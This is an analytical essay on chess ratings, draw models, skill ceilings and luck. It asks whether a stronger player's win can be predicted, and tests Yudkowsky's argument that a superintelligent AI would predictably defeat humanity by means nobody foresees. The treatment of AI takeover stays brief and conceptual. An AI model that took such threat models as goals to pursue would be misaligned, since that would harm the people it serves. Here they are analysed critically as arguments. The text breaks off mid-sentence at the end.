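# Rating systems, draws, skill ceilings and luck as limits on predicting a stronger player's win

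## The claim that a stronger player's win can be predicted

In many contests between two sides, people can predict who will win but not how. A person playing chess against Stockfish, a free program far stronger than any human, can be almost certain of losing without having any idea what move the program will make next. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the score each should expect. Several writers on artificial intelligence have used chess as a model for the broader claim that a machine better than people at reaching its goals will probably reach them, by means nobody foresaw. Whether the model fits depends on how reliably the stronger side wins. The stronger side almost always wins in chess against Stockfish, but is much less certain to win in a single evening of poker. In tic-tac-toe between two competent adults, extra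 strength makes no difference.

### Knowing the result without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", and asked what a weak player can mean by believing that Kasparov is better. The weak player cannot tell them apart by their moves, because he would predict the same next move for either man, the best one he can find himself. Yudkowsky answered that the weak player expects the game to end in a win for Kasparov rather than a draw or a win for Mr. G. The more probability he puts on a Kasparov win, the better he thinks Kasparov is.

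In the post's other example, which involves no opponent, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight at each junction, but he still expects to reach the airport. He would expect it just as firmly if the friend lived in another part of town and every turn were different. He needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a drive and knows the city.

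One commenter under the post thought this less strange than Yudkowsky made it sound, and compared the driver to a thermostat. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the room's temperature, but nobody can say when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. The temperature stays steady because the heating responds to these changes. The comparison seems right, and it also shows more clearly than the airport story that knowing someone's aim and competence lets us predict the result only when they are competent enough to handle the obstacles they meet. A thermostat holds the temperature only while the heater can cope with the cold. Similarly, a good driver gets to the airport on most days, but a closed motorway can stop any driver from getting there.

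A further difficulty is explaining how someone can be unsure of every move in a chess game but sure of the result, when everyone knows the rules, nothing is hidden, and the moves alone determine the result. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* addresses this in a footnote by distinguishing between knowing the rules and knowing what follows from them. The page is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. The rules of chess define an enormous structure of possible games, and neither humans nor Stockfish have explored more than a tiny fraction of it. A stronger player knows more about that structure than a weaker one does. When Stockfish makes a move that surprises its opponent, the opponent learns something new about the structure,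 usually that his position is worse than it looked.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article named after the novelist Vernor Vinge in the former online encyclopedia Arbital, makes this claim precise with a thought experiment. Suppose a beginner plays Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, and before each of its turns writes down a probability for every legal move. If there are twenty legal moves and he has no idea which it will choose, he gives each 5%. He then plays RandomBlue, a program that picks each move at random according to the beginner's own probabilities. His move forecasts are the same for both programs, but his forecasts for the game are nearly opposite, since he expects to lose to Deep Blue and, reasonably, to beat RandomBlue. The difference is clearest after an unlikely move, which is probably a blunder if RandomBlue plays it and improves the beginner's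 prospects, but is probably a good move he missed if Deep Blue plays it and worsens them.

A forecaster who expects the stronger player to win believes that this player chooses moves for their consequences, and does so better than the forecaster could. A beginner with unlimited computing power would not need that belief, because he could work out every continuation and determine the result from the moves themselves.

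Yudkowsky applies this to AI. In his 2023 TED talk, published online as *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he said he could not predict how a fight between people and a smarter AI would unfold, just as he could not predict the exact moves by which an audience member would lose to Stockfish. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement adds that as an AI gets smarter, its particular actions become harder to predict, while it becomes easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

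Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives a short argument that a player's moves get harder to predict as the player gets stronger: anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making them. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) goes further and presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result. One reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could in principle work through the program's calculations on paper. That is true, but no one would live long enough to finish, and in practice a prediction has to come in time to be useful. There is no comparable argument that the result gets easier to predict. That claim generalises from chess and holds only under the conditions that make chess predictable.

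### What the forecast takes for granted

The claim that a stronger player's win can be predicted depends mainly on the assumptions that greater skill nearly always shows in the result and that the contest leaves room for greater skill to make a difference.

Many games can end in a draw, so it is not obvious what counts as a player's greater strength showing in the result. The win probability is the chance of winning outright, while the expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. Suppose that, over a hundred games against the same opponent, one player wins 50 and draws 50, while another wins 75 and loses 25. Both average 0.75 points a game, but the second wins 50% more games. The draw rate, or share of games drawn, is 50% for the first player and zero for the second. Ratings forecast the expected score. Yudkowsky's definition of believing in Kasparov concerns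 winning and groups draws with losses, which slightly weakens his example, since world champions and grandmasters often draw with each other. A layman against Stockfish is a much better example, because the layman will hardly ever manage a draw.

Yudkowsky's most recent defence of the first assumption is a short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). Its target is Mr. Humman, a small-town club player who gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. He argues that good players all have different strengths and no single number can rank them. A young woman called Tessa replies that the number need not describe anything inside a player's head. For each position that might come up between two players, one could draw an arrow towards whoever would probably find the better move. The arrows will not all agree, but if nine in ten point to the same player, he will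 win most of the games. Results also carry over from one pairing to the next. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will probably beat C more often than not. The argument also allows for bad days. When Mr. Humman, short of sleep, loses to a man he normally beats three times in four, three in four is still the right forecast for their next game.

The nine-in-ten figure comes from a story, and only records of real games can show how reliably greater skill leads to wins. The account of how skill turns into results is still sound, and it suggests that the length of a contest matters. A chess game gives each player dozens of chances to choose slightly better than the other, and these slight advantages add up. The same difference in skill would matter far less in a contest decided by a single choice.

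Luck can outweigh a stronger player's advantage. Luck here means the influence on the result of events neither side controls, such as the deal of cards. Losing players often use the word more loosely. Mr. Humman blames luck for his defeat, saying that the Master happened to get a chance to take his last rook and that he had no way of seeing it coming. The Master's diagnosis was that Mr. Humman lacked foresight, so what looked like chance to the weaker player was the difference in skill. A bad hand at poker is luck, because no amount of skill would have changed the cards. Poker also has hidden information, meaning facts that matter to the contest and that only one side knows, such as the cards an opponent holds. The better player has to act on a guess, and a well-judged guess can still be wrong. Chess is a good game for testing the claim because it has no dice or concealed pieces.

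A stronger player may also have weaknesses. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played five games of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. After the second game, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that when human professionals thought AlphaGo had made a mistake, they were almost certainly wrong. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game. Yudkowsky added a note conceding that the loss had partly invalidated his post. He concluded that the program was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its odd-looking moves were too deep for humans to follow but a few were bad. He used the term "Kasparov Window" for the range of machine play that is partly superhuman but flawed enough for a human to learn its weaknesses and sometimes win.

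That concession matters for the RandomBlue argument because a surprising move from a stronger player is bad news only if most of that player's surprising moves are good, and a forecaster cannot assume this inside the Kasparov Window. AlphaGo still won the match 4–1, so a forecast that it would win the match was correct, though a forecast that it would win every game would have been wrong.

Yudkowsky judged that chess programs had left the window years earlier, but they still have some blind spots. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives a position in which White has extra pieces that can accomplish nothing while Black moves his king back and forth in safety. A human can see that it is a draw. Stockfish evaluates it as a win for White until the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, comes within range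 of its search. The program loses half a point when it mistakes a draw for a win, and only in games that reach such a position, so this is a much smaller weakness than the one Lee Sedol found.

### Tic-tac-toe and the room for skill

The second assumption fails most plainly in tic-tac-toe. The game is so small that most adults learn within a few rounds how not to lose. They complete a line if they can, block the opponent's line if they can't, answer a corner opening by taking the centre, and watch for double threats. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?*, an explainer from a site run by AI safety specialists and volunteers, explains that every position has a best move, or several equally good ones, that nobody can improve on, so there is no undiscovered strategy with which a superintelligent computer could beat a careful adult. Against that adult, a computer that also makes no mistakes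 has a win probability of zero, an expected score of one half and a draw rate of 100%.

Perfect play is play that never worsens the result the player could force from the position. When both sides play perfectly, more intelligence cannot help, and the game has reached its skill ceiling. This is the point beyond which better play cannot improve results, either because play is already perfect or because nothing will make an opponent err. The ceiling depends as much on the opponent as on the game. A perfect tic-tac-toe player will repeatedly beat a four-year-old who forgets to block, much as Stockfish repeatedly beats human chess players.

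The small game's result is, if anything, easier to predict than that of a chess game, and so are a strong player's moves, since everyone knows the good ones. But the right prediction is a draw, so a forecaster who reasoned that the computer will win because it is far more intelligent would be wrong every time.

People are also bad at judging where a skill ceiling lies. Mr. Humman is sure that anyone who has learnt the main ideas of chess has reached a "top tier" with nothing above it, although a neighbour beat him so regularly that he stopped playing him. Regular defeats are good evidence that the ceiling is higher, and so is a steady supply of new strategies. AISafety.info treats such a supply as proof that a domain is "rich", meaning roughly that it has too many options for us to search or allows ways to succeed that we have not foreseen. A ceiling set by the rules also limits only players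 who follow them. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky distinguishes chess as a set of rules from chess in a real room, where a player could bribe the opponent or rearrange the board while he looks away.

Even in a game with a high skill ceiling, skill matters little if one side starts too far behind. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* imagines a chess game in which a superintelligence has only its king and pawns against a full set of pieces, and predicts that a human without much practice would win easily. The essay also considers StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time, and suggests that delaying the superintelligence's start by thirty seconds would probably let great human players beat it consistently. Both are thought experiments and were not tested in actual games. The chess example is convincing because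 the handicap is so large, but for the same reason it doesn't show how a player a thousand rating points stronger would fare with a smaller handicap, such as a missing knight. The StarCraft guess could easily be wrong in either direction. Whether the stronger player wins depends on how large the skill gap is relative to the handicap, and the same applies to draws and luck.

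## From a rating gap to an expected score

Comparing a skill gap with a handicap or with luck requires a measure of the gap. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, developed for the United States Chess Federation. The federation has used it since 1960, and FIDE, the World Chess Federation, adopted it in 1970. Elo derived an expected score from a difference in ratings by treating a game as a comparison of two performances.

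### Performances that vary

Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) around an average level. He granted that performance in a single game is an abstraction that can't be measured objectively. The only other assumption the model needs is that whoever performs better in a game wins it. *How Elo Ratings Actually Work*, an article on the chess site Lichess, compares this to a card game in which each player draws from his own deck and the higher card wins. A 1600 player's deck holds mostly cards near 1600, with a few 1400s and 1800s. A stronger player's deck has the same spread but higher cards, so he usually but not always wins.

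Elo set the standard deviation of one player's performances at 200 points, so about two-thirds of them fall within 200 points of his average. When two players meet, the difference between their performances also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is the rating gap, d, and its standard deviation is 200 × √2, or about 283 points, because the two variances add. The stronger player loses when the difference is below zero. If d is 200, zero lies 0.71 standard deviations below the mean, and 24% of the distribution lies below zero, so the stronger player's expected score is 0.76. This is Thurstone's model, which psychologists had used since the 1920s to analyse people's preferences between pairs of things. The model doesn't include draws, but the rating system counts a draw as half a win.

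The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, starts from odds. Each player has a positive strength w, and A beats B with probability w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)), so a player with ten times the strength of his opponent has odds of 10 to 1. Now let the rating R be a logarithm of strength, so that w = 10^(R/400). Dividing through by w(A) gives the formula that most people now mean by "Elo":

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

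Here E is A's expected score and d is A's rating minus B's. The graph of E against d is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped like Elo's original curve but approaches 0 and 1 more slowly.

The University at Buffalo course notes *Chess Ratings* (2024) derive the same formula from a duel between a batter and a pitcher. Each has his own probability of doing well in an exchange, and they repeat the exchange until one does well and the other does badly. Suppose the batter does well three-quarters of the time and the pitcher half the time. The batter then wins an exchange with probability 3/4 × 1/2 and loses it with probability 1/4 × 1/2, so his odds of winning the duel are 3 to 1. In general, the batter's odds of winning are his odds of doing well divided by the pitcher's, which is the Bradley-Terry rule. The duel resembles a chess game more than drawing a single card from a deck does, although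 one good move rarely decides a chess game.

The 400 is there for convenience. American players already thought of 200 points as the width of a class, such as "expert" or "master". With 400 in the formula, a 200-point gap gives odds of √10 to 1, or about 3.16 to 1, close to the 3.17 to 1 that Elo's normal curve gives.

| Rating gap | Expected score, logistic | Odds, logistic | Expected score, normal | Odds, normal |
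|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 | 0.92 | 12 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 | 0.998 | 430 to 1 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.99999 | 90,000 to 1 |

The normal and logistic curves give nearly the same expected score for gaps up to about 300 points. At 1,200 points, both make a win for the stronger player almost certain, but their estimates of how often he won't win differ ninetyfold. Elo suspected that the logistic curve described large gaps better, but wrote that nobody had run the test that would settle the question. In his second edition, he reported that both federations had switched their computers to the logistic formula. Even so, the table that FIDE (2023) approved for use from March 2024 matches Elo's old normal-curve table entry for entry.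 Its value of 1.0 for every gap above 735 points is rounded, so it doesn't rule out upsets.

### Moving the ratings after a game

The expected score also drives the rule for changing a rating:

R' = R + K(S − E)

R is the old rating and R' the new one. S is the actual score, which is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. K sets how far one game can move a rating. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players below 2400 and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. A beginner's rating can therefore adjust quickly to their playing strength, while a grandmaster's changes little with each game.

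In the Lichess article's example, a player rated 1683 beats one rated 1732, with K at 24. The winner's expected score is 0.43, so he gains 24 × 0.57, or about 14 points, and moves up to 1697. If his opponent has the same K, he drops to 1718. If the favourite had won, the underdog would have lost only 10 points. In a rematch, the underdog's expected score would be 0.47.

Elo defended the rule as a running average that gives recent games more weight. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (Szczecinski and Djebbi, 2019) sets out a firmer justification in full. Each update is one step of logistic regression, a standard method for fitting probabilities to yes-or-no outcomes, and the ratings are the quantities to fit. Each game enters the calculation as +1 for one player, −1 for the opponent and 0 for everybody else. The forecast E is then given a penalty that is larger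 the more surprising the result, −ln E if the player won and −ln(1 − E) if he lost. In the example, a forecast of 0.43 followed by a win gives a penalty of 0.84.

Moving the rating down the slope of the penalty makes the penalty smaller. The slope is −c(1 − E) after a win and cE after a loss, where c is the constant ln(10)/400, about 0.0058. Both expressions equal −c(S − E), so a downhill step in proportion to the slope changes the rating by a constant times (S − E). This is Elo's rule, with K as the constant. In the example, the step reduces the penalty for the same result from 0.84 to 0.76. A full regression would repeat such steps over all the games until the ratings stopped changing. Elo's rule takes one step after each game and doesn't revisit it, which also lets a rating follow a player who is improving. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that Elo's rule matches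 the downhill step exactly only for the logistic curve. With Elo's original normal curve, the correct step contains an extra factor that depends on the rating gap.

A player who keeps scoring above his expected score gains points until his expected score catches up with his results. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, proved a version of this for players whose results follow the Bradley-Terry model. Once the ratings settle, they remain slightly biased, but the forecasts for each player are right when averaged over the opponents he usually meets. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) gives a similar guarantee with no assumption about how the results arise, provided a player appears often enough. It illustrates this with Chatbot Arena, a site that rates AI models from people's votes between pairs of answers.

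Both guarantees concern an average. A rating system could overestimate a player's score against weak opponents and underestimate it against strong ones, and still predict the right total. So a system that meets both guarantees is good evidence about the next ordinary game, but much weaker evidence about a game against someone far outside the usual range.

### What a rating refers to

Forecasts depend only on the difference between two players' ratings, so none would change if FIDE added 1,000 points to every player. Elo took 2000 as the mark of a strong club player because American players were used to it, and he set the scale high enough that nobody's rating would go negative. The size of a point is also arbitrary. FIFA, which ranks national football teams by a version of Elo's method, divides the rating difference by 600 where FIDE divides it by 400, so a 400-point lead means a ratio of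 expected scores of 10 to 1 in chess but less than 5 to 1 in FIFA's formula.

A rating also measures a player only against the pool of players who produced it. The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) mentions a rating of 1704 for the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, on a scale that started every team at 1500. That rating can't be compared with a chess player's. Comparisons can also mislead within chess. Chess.com ratings run more than 200 points above FIDE's for much the same titled players, and the Lichess article repeats the common view that many Indian players are underrated because they play mostly among themselves.

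A game counts towards FIDE's standard rating only if each player has at least an hour, or two hours if either player is rated 2400 or higher. FIDE rates faster games under separate regulations. A standard rating therefore describes how well someone scores in slow games. It may also be a fair guide to their results at five minutes a game, but the rating formula gives no reason to assume so.

### Ten to one, twice over

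If A has odds of 10 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 10 to 1 against C, the logistic model gives A odds of 100 to 1 against C. Each 10-to-1 advantage is a gap of 400 rating points, so A is rated 800 points above C. Elo derived the logistic scale by assuming that odds multiply in this way, then taking logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition.

The rule is an assumption about players. In Elo's normal model the rating gaps add up too, yet two 10-to-1 advantages combine into about 260 to 1. Stronger players could also win less often than either model predicts. If every player fell ill before one game in fifty and lost it, nobody's odds could exceed 49 to 1, however many links the chain had, and the effect would be hard to see in the results of evenly matched games. C's style might also trouble A, which would make their results against B a poor guide to how they would do against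 each other.

Additivity lets the system forecast games that nobody has played. The Buffalo notes put the best chess programs above 3600 and the top of "Class E", a group of modest but keen tournament players, at 1200. A gap of 2,400 points means odds of a million to one. No Class E player has played a million games against a top program to check this. Programs earn such ratings mainly against other programs, and a 1200 player mainly meets people near 1200. The million-to-one figure comes from a chain of opponents in between, each somewhat weaker than the last, and the assumption that the odds multiply at each step.

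Direct evidence about large rating gaps is scarce almost everywhere because organisers try to avoid mismatches. Fenner, Levene and Loizou (2011), in *A Discrete Evolutionary Model for Chess Players' Ratings*, note that many tournaments divide entrants into sections by strength. The scarcity is extreme in online Ludo, a dice-based board game. Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, sorted about 4.2 million real games by rating gap and found only five with a gap above 500 points. Ratings in that pool ranged only from 776 to 1452, which left little room for gaps that large.

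FIDE's rules are a sensible way to run a rating list, but they also limit how well ratings reflect the stronger player's real chances in lopsided games. For players below 2650, any gap above 400 points counts as 400 when FIDE calculates rating changes. A 2300 player who beats a 1500 player therefore gains 1.6 points, whereas the full table would give none. In rapid and blitz chess, FIDE's *Table of changes* (2024) excludes some games between players 600 or more points apart.

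A match between the two players would not help much. Elo pointed out that a perfect score gives no definite rating, since any sufficiently large gap explains it. FIDE lists 800 points for a 100% score in its table and calls the figure notional. Suppose two players 1,200 points apart play 100 games without draws. The stronger player has about a 90% chance of winning all 100 if the logistic curve is right, and about a 99.9% chance if the normal curve is right. He will probably win every game either way, so the result will be very weak evidence of whether his odds in each game are 1,000 to 1 or 90,000 to 1.

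Errors also build up along a chain. With three links of 400 points each and 100 games per link, again without draws, chance alone leaves an uncertainty of about 60 points on each link and 105 points on the whole chain. That is enough to multiply or divide the final odds by 1.8, which is tolerable if the links share no common error. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti's bound on the error of Elo ratings allows for larger errors, since it grows exponentially with the spread of strength in the pool. But it is a worst-case bound, and typical errors may be much smaller. If two groups of players never meet, even indirectly, no method can place them on one scale.

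An error does more damage when it runs in the same direction at every link, and FIDE has had to correct one of this kind. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) reports that results from 53,305 tournaments between 2010 and 2014 did not follow the official table. On 1 March 2024 the federation raised all ratings below 2000, moving a player on 1000 up to 1400 and a player on 1500 up to 1700. By the logistic formula, this adjustment alone cut a 2000 player's odds against a 1000 player from 316 to 1 to 32 to 1. The older figure was an extrapolation, and if the new ratings are right, it was ten times too high.

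The difference between odds of 1,000 to 1 and a million to 1 hardly matters for forecasting a single game. It matters more whether the true curve keeps rising towards certainty or levels off at, say, 95%, and a forecaster cannot learn that from a rating list built from closely matched games.

### Uncertain ratings

Elo's formula treats a rating based on ten games the same as one based on a thousand. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, Glickman (2000) called this the Elo system's fundamental weakness. His own Glicko system, from the mid-1990s, gives each player a second number, the ratings deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. Glickman explains in *Glicko-Boost* that new results typically change a player's rating a lot when the deviation is large. The deviation grows again when the player stops playing. Glicko-2 adds a third number for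 how erratically the player's strength changes.

Microsoft's TrueSkill extends the same idea to games with teams or many players. It represents a player's skill as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and assumes that performance varies around that skill with standard deviation β. For two equally uncertain players, Maitra and colleagues give the first player's win probability as Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2(σ² + β²))), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to the given point. When σ is zero, this is Thurstone's model. On Elo's scale, with β at 200, a player with a 400-point lead has a win probability of 0.92 if both skills are known exactly. If σ is also 200, the probability falls to 0.84, because the apparent favourite may not be the better player.

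That adjustment makes forecasts about newcomers better reflect the uncertainty in their ratings, but extrapolating to very large gaps is no safer. σ measures uncertainty about where two players stand on the curve, and it shrinks as they play more games even if the curve has the wrong shape.

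## How draws, ceilings and luck cap the chance of winning

A 200-point rating lead gives an expected score of 0.76, but the stronger player's chance of winning also depends on how often the players draw. The stronger player could win 76% of the games and draw none, or win 52%, draw 48% and lose none. If E is the expected score and D the draw rate, the win probability is E − D/2. It ranges from 2E − 1, when the stronger player never loses, to E, when there are no draws. This range narrows as the expected score rises. A 400-point lead puts the win probability between 82% and 91%, and an 800-point lead puts it between 98% and 99%. Draws therefore hardly affect the forecast when the expected score is very high. But such a score may be impossible for any player to reach if draws are common, if better play soon stops mattering, or if luck decides enough of the results.

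### Adding draws to the model

Some of the early work on draws concerned preferences rather than games. Agresti (1992) gives the example of wine tasters who compare brands of chardonnay two at a time. A taster may have no preference, and the Bradley-Terry model has no place for that answer. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed that a judge declares a tie when the difference between two items is too small to notice. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), a paper on training language models from people's preferences, quotes their phrase for this, a "threshold of sensory perception". In chess, the equivalent is that a player has to outperform his opponent by more than some threshold t to win:

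P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d − t)/400))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d + t)/400))

Here d is the strength gap, and the remainder is the probability of a draw. The threshold acts as a drawing margin, the most advantage a side can concede without losing.

Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a different requirement. Bradley and Terry had made the ratio of wins to losses equal to the ratio of the players' strengths, and the threshold breaks this rule. To keep it, Davidson made the draw probability proportional to the geometric mean of the other two:

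P(draw) = κ × √(P(win) × P(loss))

The number κ (kappa) sets how often games are drawn. Two equal players draw with probability κ / (2 + κ), so κ = 2 means they draw half their games.

In a forum discussion of Szczecinski and Djebbi's paper, the chess programmer Daniel Shawul said that he and a co-author had compared three draw models and found that Davidson's fitted chess results best. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, objects to how Davidson's model measures strength. Suppose one player beats another 48–24 over 72 games. If there were no draws, the model rates the winner twice as strong as the loser, a gap of 120 Elo points. If the same score came from 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws, it rates him four times as strong, a gap of 241 points. Edwards prefers to estimate strengths from the scores and fit the draw rate afterwards. The choice makes little difference when forecasting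 the next game between these two players, since either method can reproduce their record, but it matters when someone applies the strength estimate to a setting with a different draw rate.

### The draw rate hidden in Elo's rule

Elo's rule gives half a point for a draw without stating how often draws should happen. Szczecinski and Djebbi worked backwards to find probabilities under which the rule is still an exact downhill step on the penalty for a surprising result. If p is the expected score from the logistic formula, they are:

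- win: p²
- draw: 2p(1 − p)
- loss: (1 − p)²

These would be a player's probabilities if each chess game consisted of two independent smaller games, each of which he won with probability p. Winning both would win the chess game, and splitting them would draw it. His expected score is p² + p(1 − p), which simplifies to p. The penalty is −2 ln p after a win and −2 ln(1 − p) after a loss. After a draw it is −ln p − ln(1 − p), plus a constant, so its slope is halfway between the other two, which is why a draw counts as half a win in the update.

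Szczecinski and Djebbi show that, apart from a change of scale, the model implied by Elo's rule is Davidson's with κ = 2. Under this model, a player rated 200 points higher wins about 58% of games, draws 37% and loses 6%. Elo's expected score for that player is 0.76, and reading it as a win probability would overstate the chance of winning by 18 percentage points. Two equal players draw 50% of their games, and Elo's rule has no setting that changes this.

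A draw rate of one half is wrong for most competitions. Teams in the English Premier League, the top division of English football, drew about a quarter of their games over ten seasons, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.7. Szczecinski and Djebbi found that forecasts with κ = 2 were particularly poor. With κ at 0.7 or 1, the forecasts came fairly close to those implied by the bookmaker Bet365's odds, though the bookmaker did better in nine of the ten seasons. Elo ratings can still rank players sensibly with the wrong draw rate, but calculating win probabilities from them requires a separate estimate of how often the players draw.

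No single draw rate fits all chess games. Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* (2026) reports that more than 70% of games between elite grandmasters end in draws. Glickman, the statistician behind the Glicko system, had analyzed 19,453 master games from 1995 to 2007 between players no more than 200 points apart. He found that draws became more likely as the players' average rating rose, even after he allowed for the rating gap between them.

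His new model builds this in. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes a player's strength as θ, where θ = 0 is a rating of 1500 and each unit is about 174 points. Leaving out the advantage of playing White, the three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

win : loss : draw = e^(θ₁) : e^(θ₂) : e^(β₀ + (1 + β₁)(θ₁ + θ₂)/2)

If β₁ is zero, this is Davidson's model with κ = e^(β₀). If β₁ is positive, κ grows with the players' average strength. Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Open, a tournament that brings together players of very different strengths, and estimated β₀ at −0.47 and β₁ at 0.12. The full model fitted clearly better than versions with a fixed draw rate. Its draw rate for two equal players is 24% at 1500 and 28% near 1850. (The paper prints 49% for the stronger pair, but its own equation gives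 28%.)

Extending the same equation to two players rated 2800 gives 43%, far below the 70% seen among elite players. The US Open has few such players, and Glickman grants that a linear dependence on average strength may be too simple. The direction of the effect is well supported, but these estimates shouldn't be extended to players much stronger than those in the data.

### A strength gap that almost disappears

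Correspondence chess, in which players often use computer engines, is an extreme case, with about 95% of games drawn. In Davidson's model, equal players draw 95% of the time when κ is 38. If one player is 200 points stronger, enough for an expected score of 0.76 if there were no draws, his strength is √10, or 3.16, times his opponent's. He then has a 4.4% chance of winning, a 94.2% chance of drawing and a 1.4% chance of losing, which gives him an expected score of 0.515. An ordinary Elo list, which is calculated only from scores, would put the two players about 10 points apart.

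| Model, with a strength gap of 200 points | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draws | 76% | 0% | 24% | 0.76 |
| Implied by Elo's rule | 58% | 37% | 6% | 0.76 |
| Davidson, equals draw 95% | 4.4% | 94.2% | 1.4% | 0.515 |
| Rao-Kupper, equals draw 95% | 7.5% | 91.7% | 0.8% | 0.533 |

The player is still 3.16 times as likely to win as to lose, but he rarely wins. The last two rows also differ noticeably, even though both models give equal players the same chance of a draw, and the difference grows with the rating gap. To win half his games outright, a player would need a lead of about 640 points in the Rao-Kupper model and about 1,260 in Davidson's. Only results between unequal players can show which model is more accurate.

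The weaker player's style can also matter. *A Statistical Model for Chess Tournaments with Draws* (2026) gives each player a strength and a "solidity", and makes draws proportional to the product of the two players' solidities. Fitted to the 2011 European Team Championship, the model rates Germany and Azerbaijan almost equal in strength but Azerbaijan as much more solid. Germany had seven wins, a draw and a loss, and Azerbaijan had six wins, two draws and a loss. One extra draw is weak evidence of a difference in solidity. The paper also presents the close match between the teams' actual and expected scores as a sign of good calibration, but the fitting method forces that match almost automatically. The idea is still plausible, because a player who needs only to avoid losing can often choose quieter positions. A model with one draw rate for everybody doesn't account for this.

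### Winning needs an opponent's mistake

As the gap between two players grows, Elo's implied model, Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's model all wrongly predict that the stronger player's chance of winning approaches 100% and draws disappear. In Davidson's formula, the draw probability is proportional to the square root of the product of the win and loss probabilities, so a player who never loses can never draw. But a perfect tic-tac-toe player never loses to a careful adult and draws every game.

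A better guide comes from the definition of perfect play. Call a position won, drawn or lost for a player according to the result he could force from it. On his own turn, his best move preserves that result and no move improves it. If a game starts from a drawn position, the stronger player therefore can't reach a won position by himself. His opponent has to make a move that turns a position he could have held into a lost one. So, in any game that perfect play draws:

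P(stronger side wins) ≤ P(weaker side makes a losing mistake)

The bound holds however strong the stronger side is. It also holds when that side sets a trap, because a deliberately bad move wins only if the opponent answers it badly enough. As the Harvard Gazette notes, neither side can win at checkers unless the other makes a mistake. Chess probably works the same way, although nobody has proved it. If White could force a win, the bound wouldn't apply to a stronger player with the white pieces.

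Suppose the weaker player makes 40 moves in a game, and each move has the same independent chance of being a losing mistake. The table gives the best results anyone could achieve against him by punishing every such mistake and never losing.

| Chance of a losing mistake per move | Highest win probability | Highest expected score | Equivalent rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.5% | 0.99 | 850 |
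| 5% | 87% | 0.94 | 465 |
| 1% | 33% | 0.67 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.52 | 14 |

Against someone who makes a losing mistake once in a hundred moves, even a perfect player would score only as well as a player rated 120 points above that opponent. The expected score in the rating formula keeps rising as the rating gap grows, but a skill ceiling prevents anyone from getting far enough ahead to reach the higher values.

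In real games, mistakes aren't spread evenly. A player can give up small advantages without making a losing mistake, but this uses up his drawing margin and usually leaves him with positions that are harder to hold. A strong opponent can also aim for those positions. In tic-tac-toe, for example, opening in the centre and opening in a corner are both perfect moves, but four of the eight replies to the centre lose, compared with seven of the eight replies to a corner. Against a beginner who replies at random, the corner therefore gives a forced win seven times in eight, and the centre only half the time.

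A player can therefore improve his results even after his play is perfect, by learning which drawn positions his opponent handles worst. The limit on his chance of winning then depends on how often the opponent goes wrong in the hardest positions he can create. That limit is very low only when the opponent can find an adequate move in almost every position. Austin Lockwood, an official of the International Correspondence Chess Federation, told the Harvard Gazette that strong players find it increasingly hard to beat even relatively weaker ones, which he linked to players' growing reliance on engines.

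### Results that skill cannot change

*Ludometrics* (2018) treats luck and skill as separate scales rather than opposite ends of one. It places tic-tac-toe low on both, slot machines high on luck and low on skill, chess low on luck and high on skill, and poker high on both.

To represent luck, Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, imagine that a coin toss decides a share c of the games and skill decides the rest. On Elo's scale, and without draws, the stronger player's win probability is then

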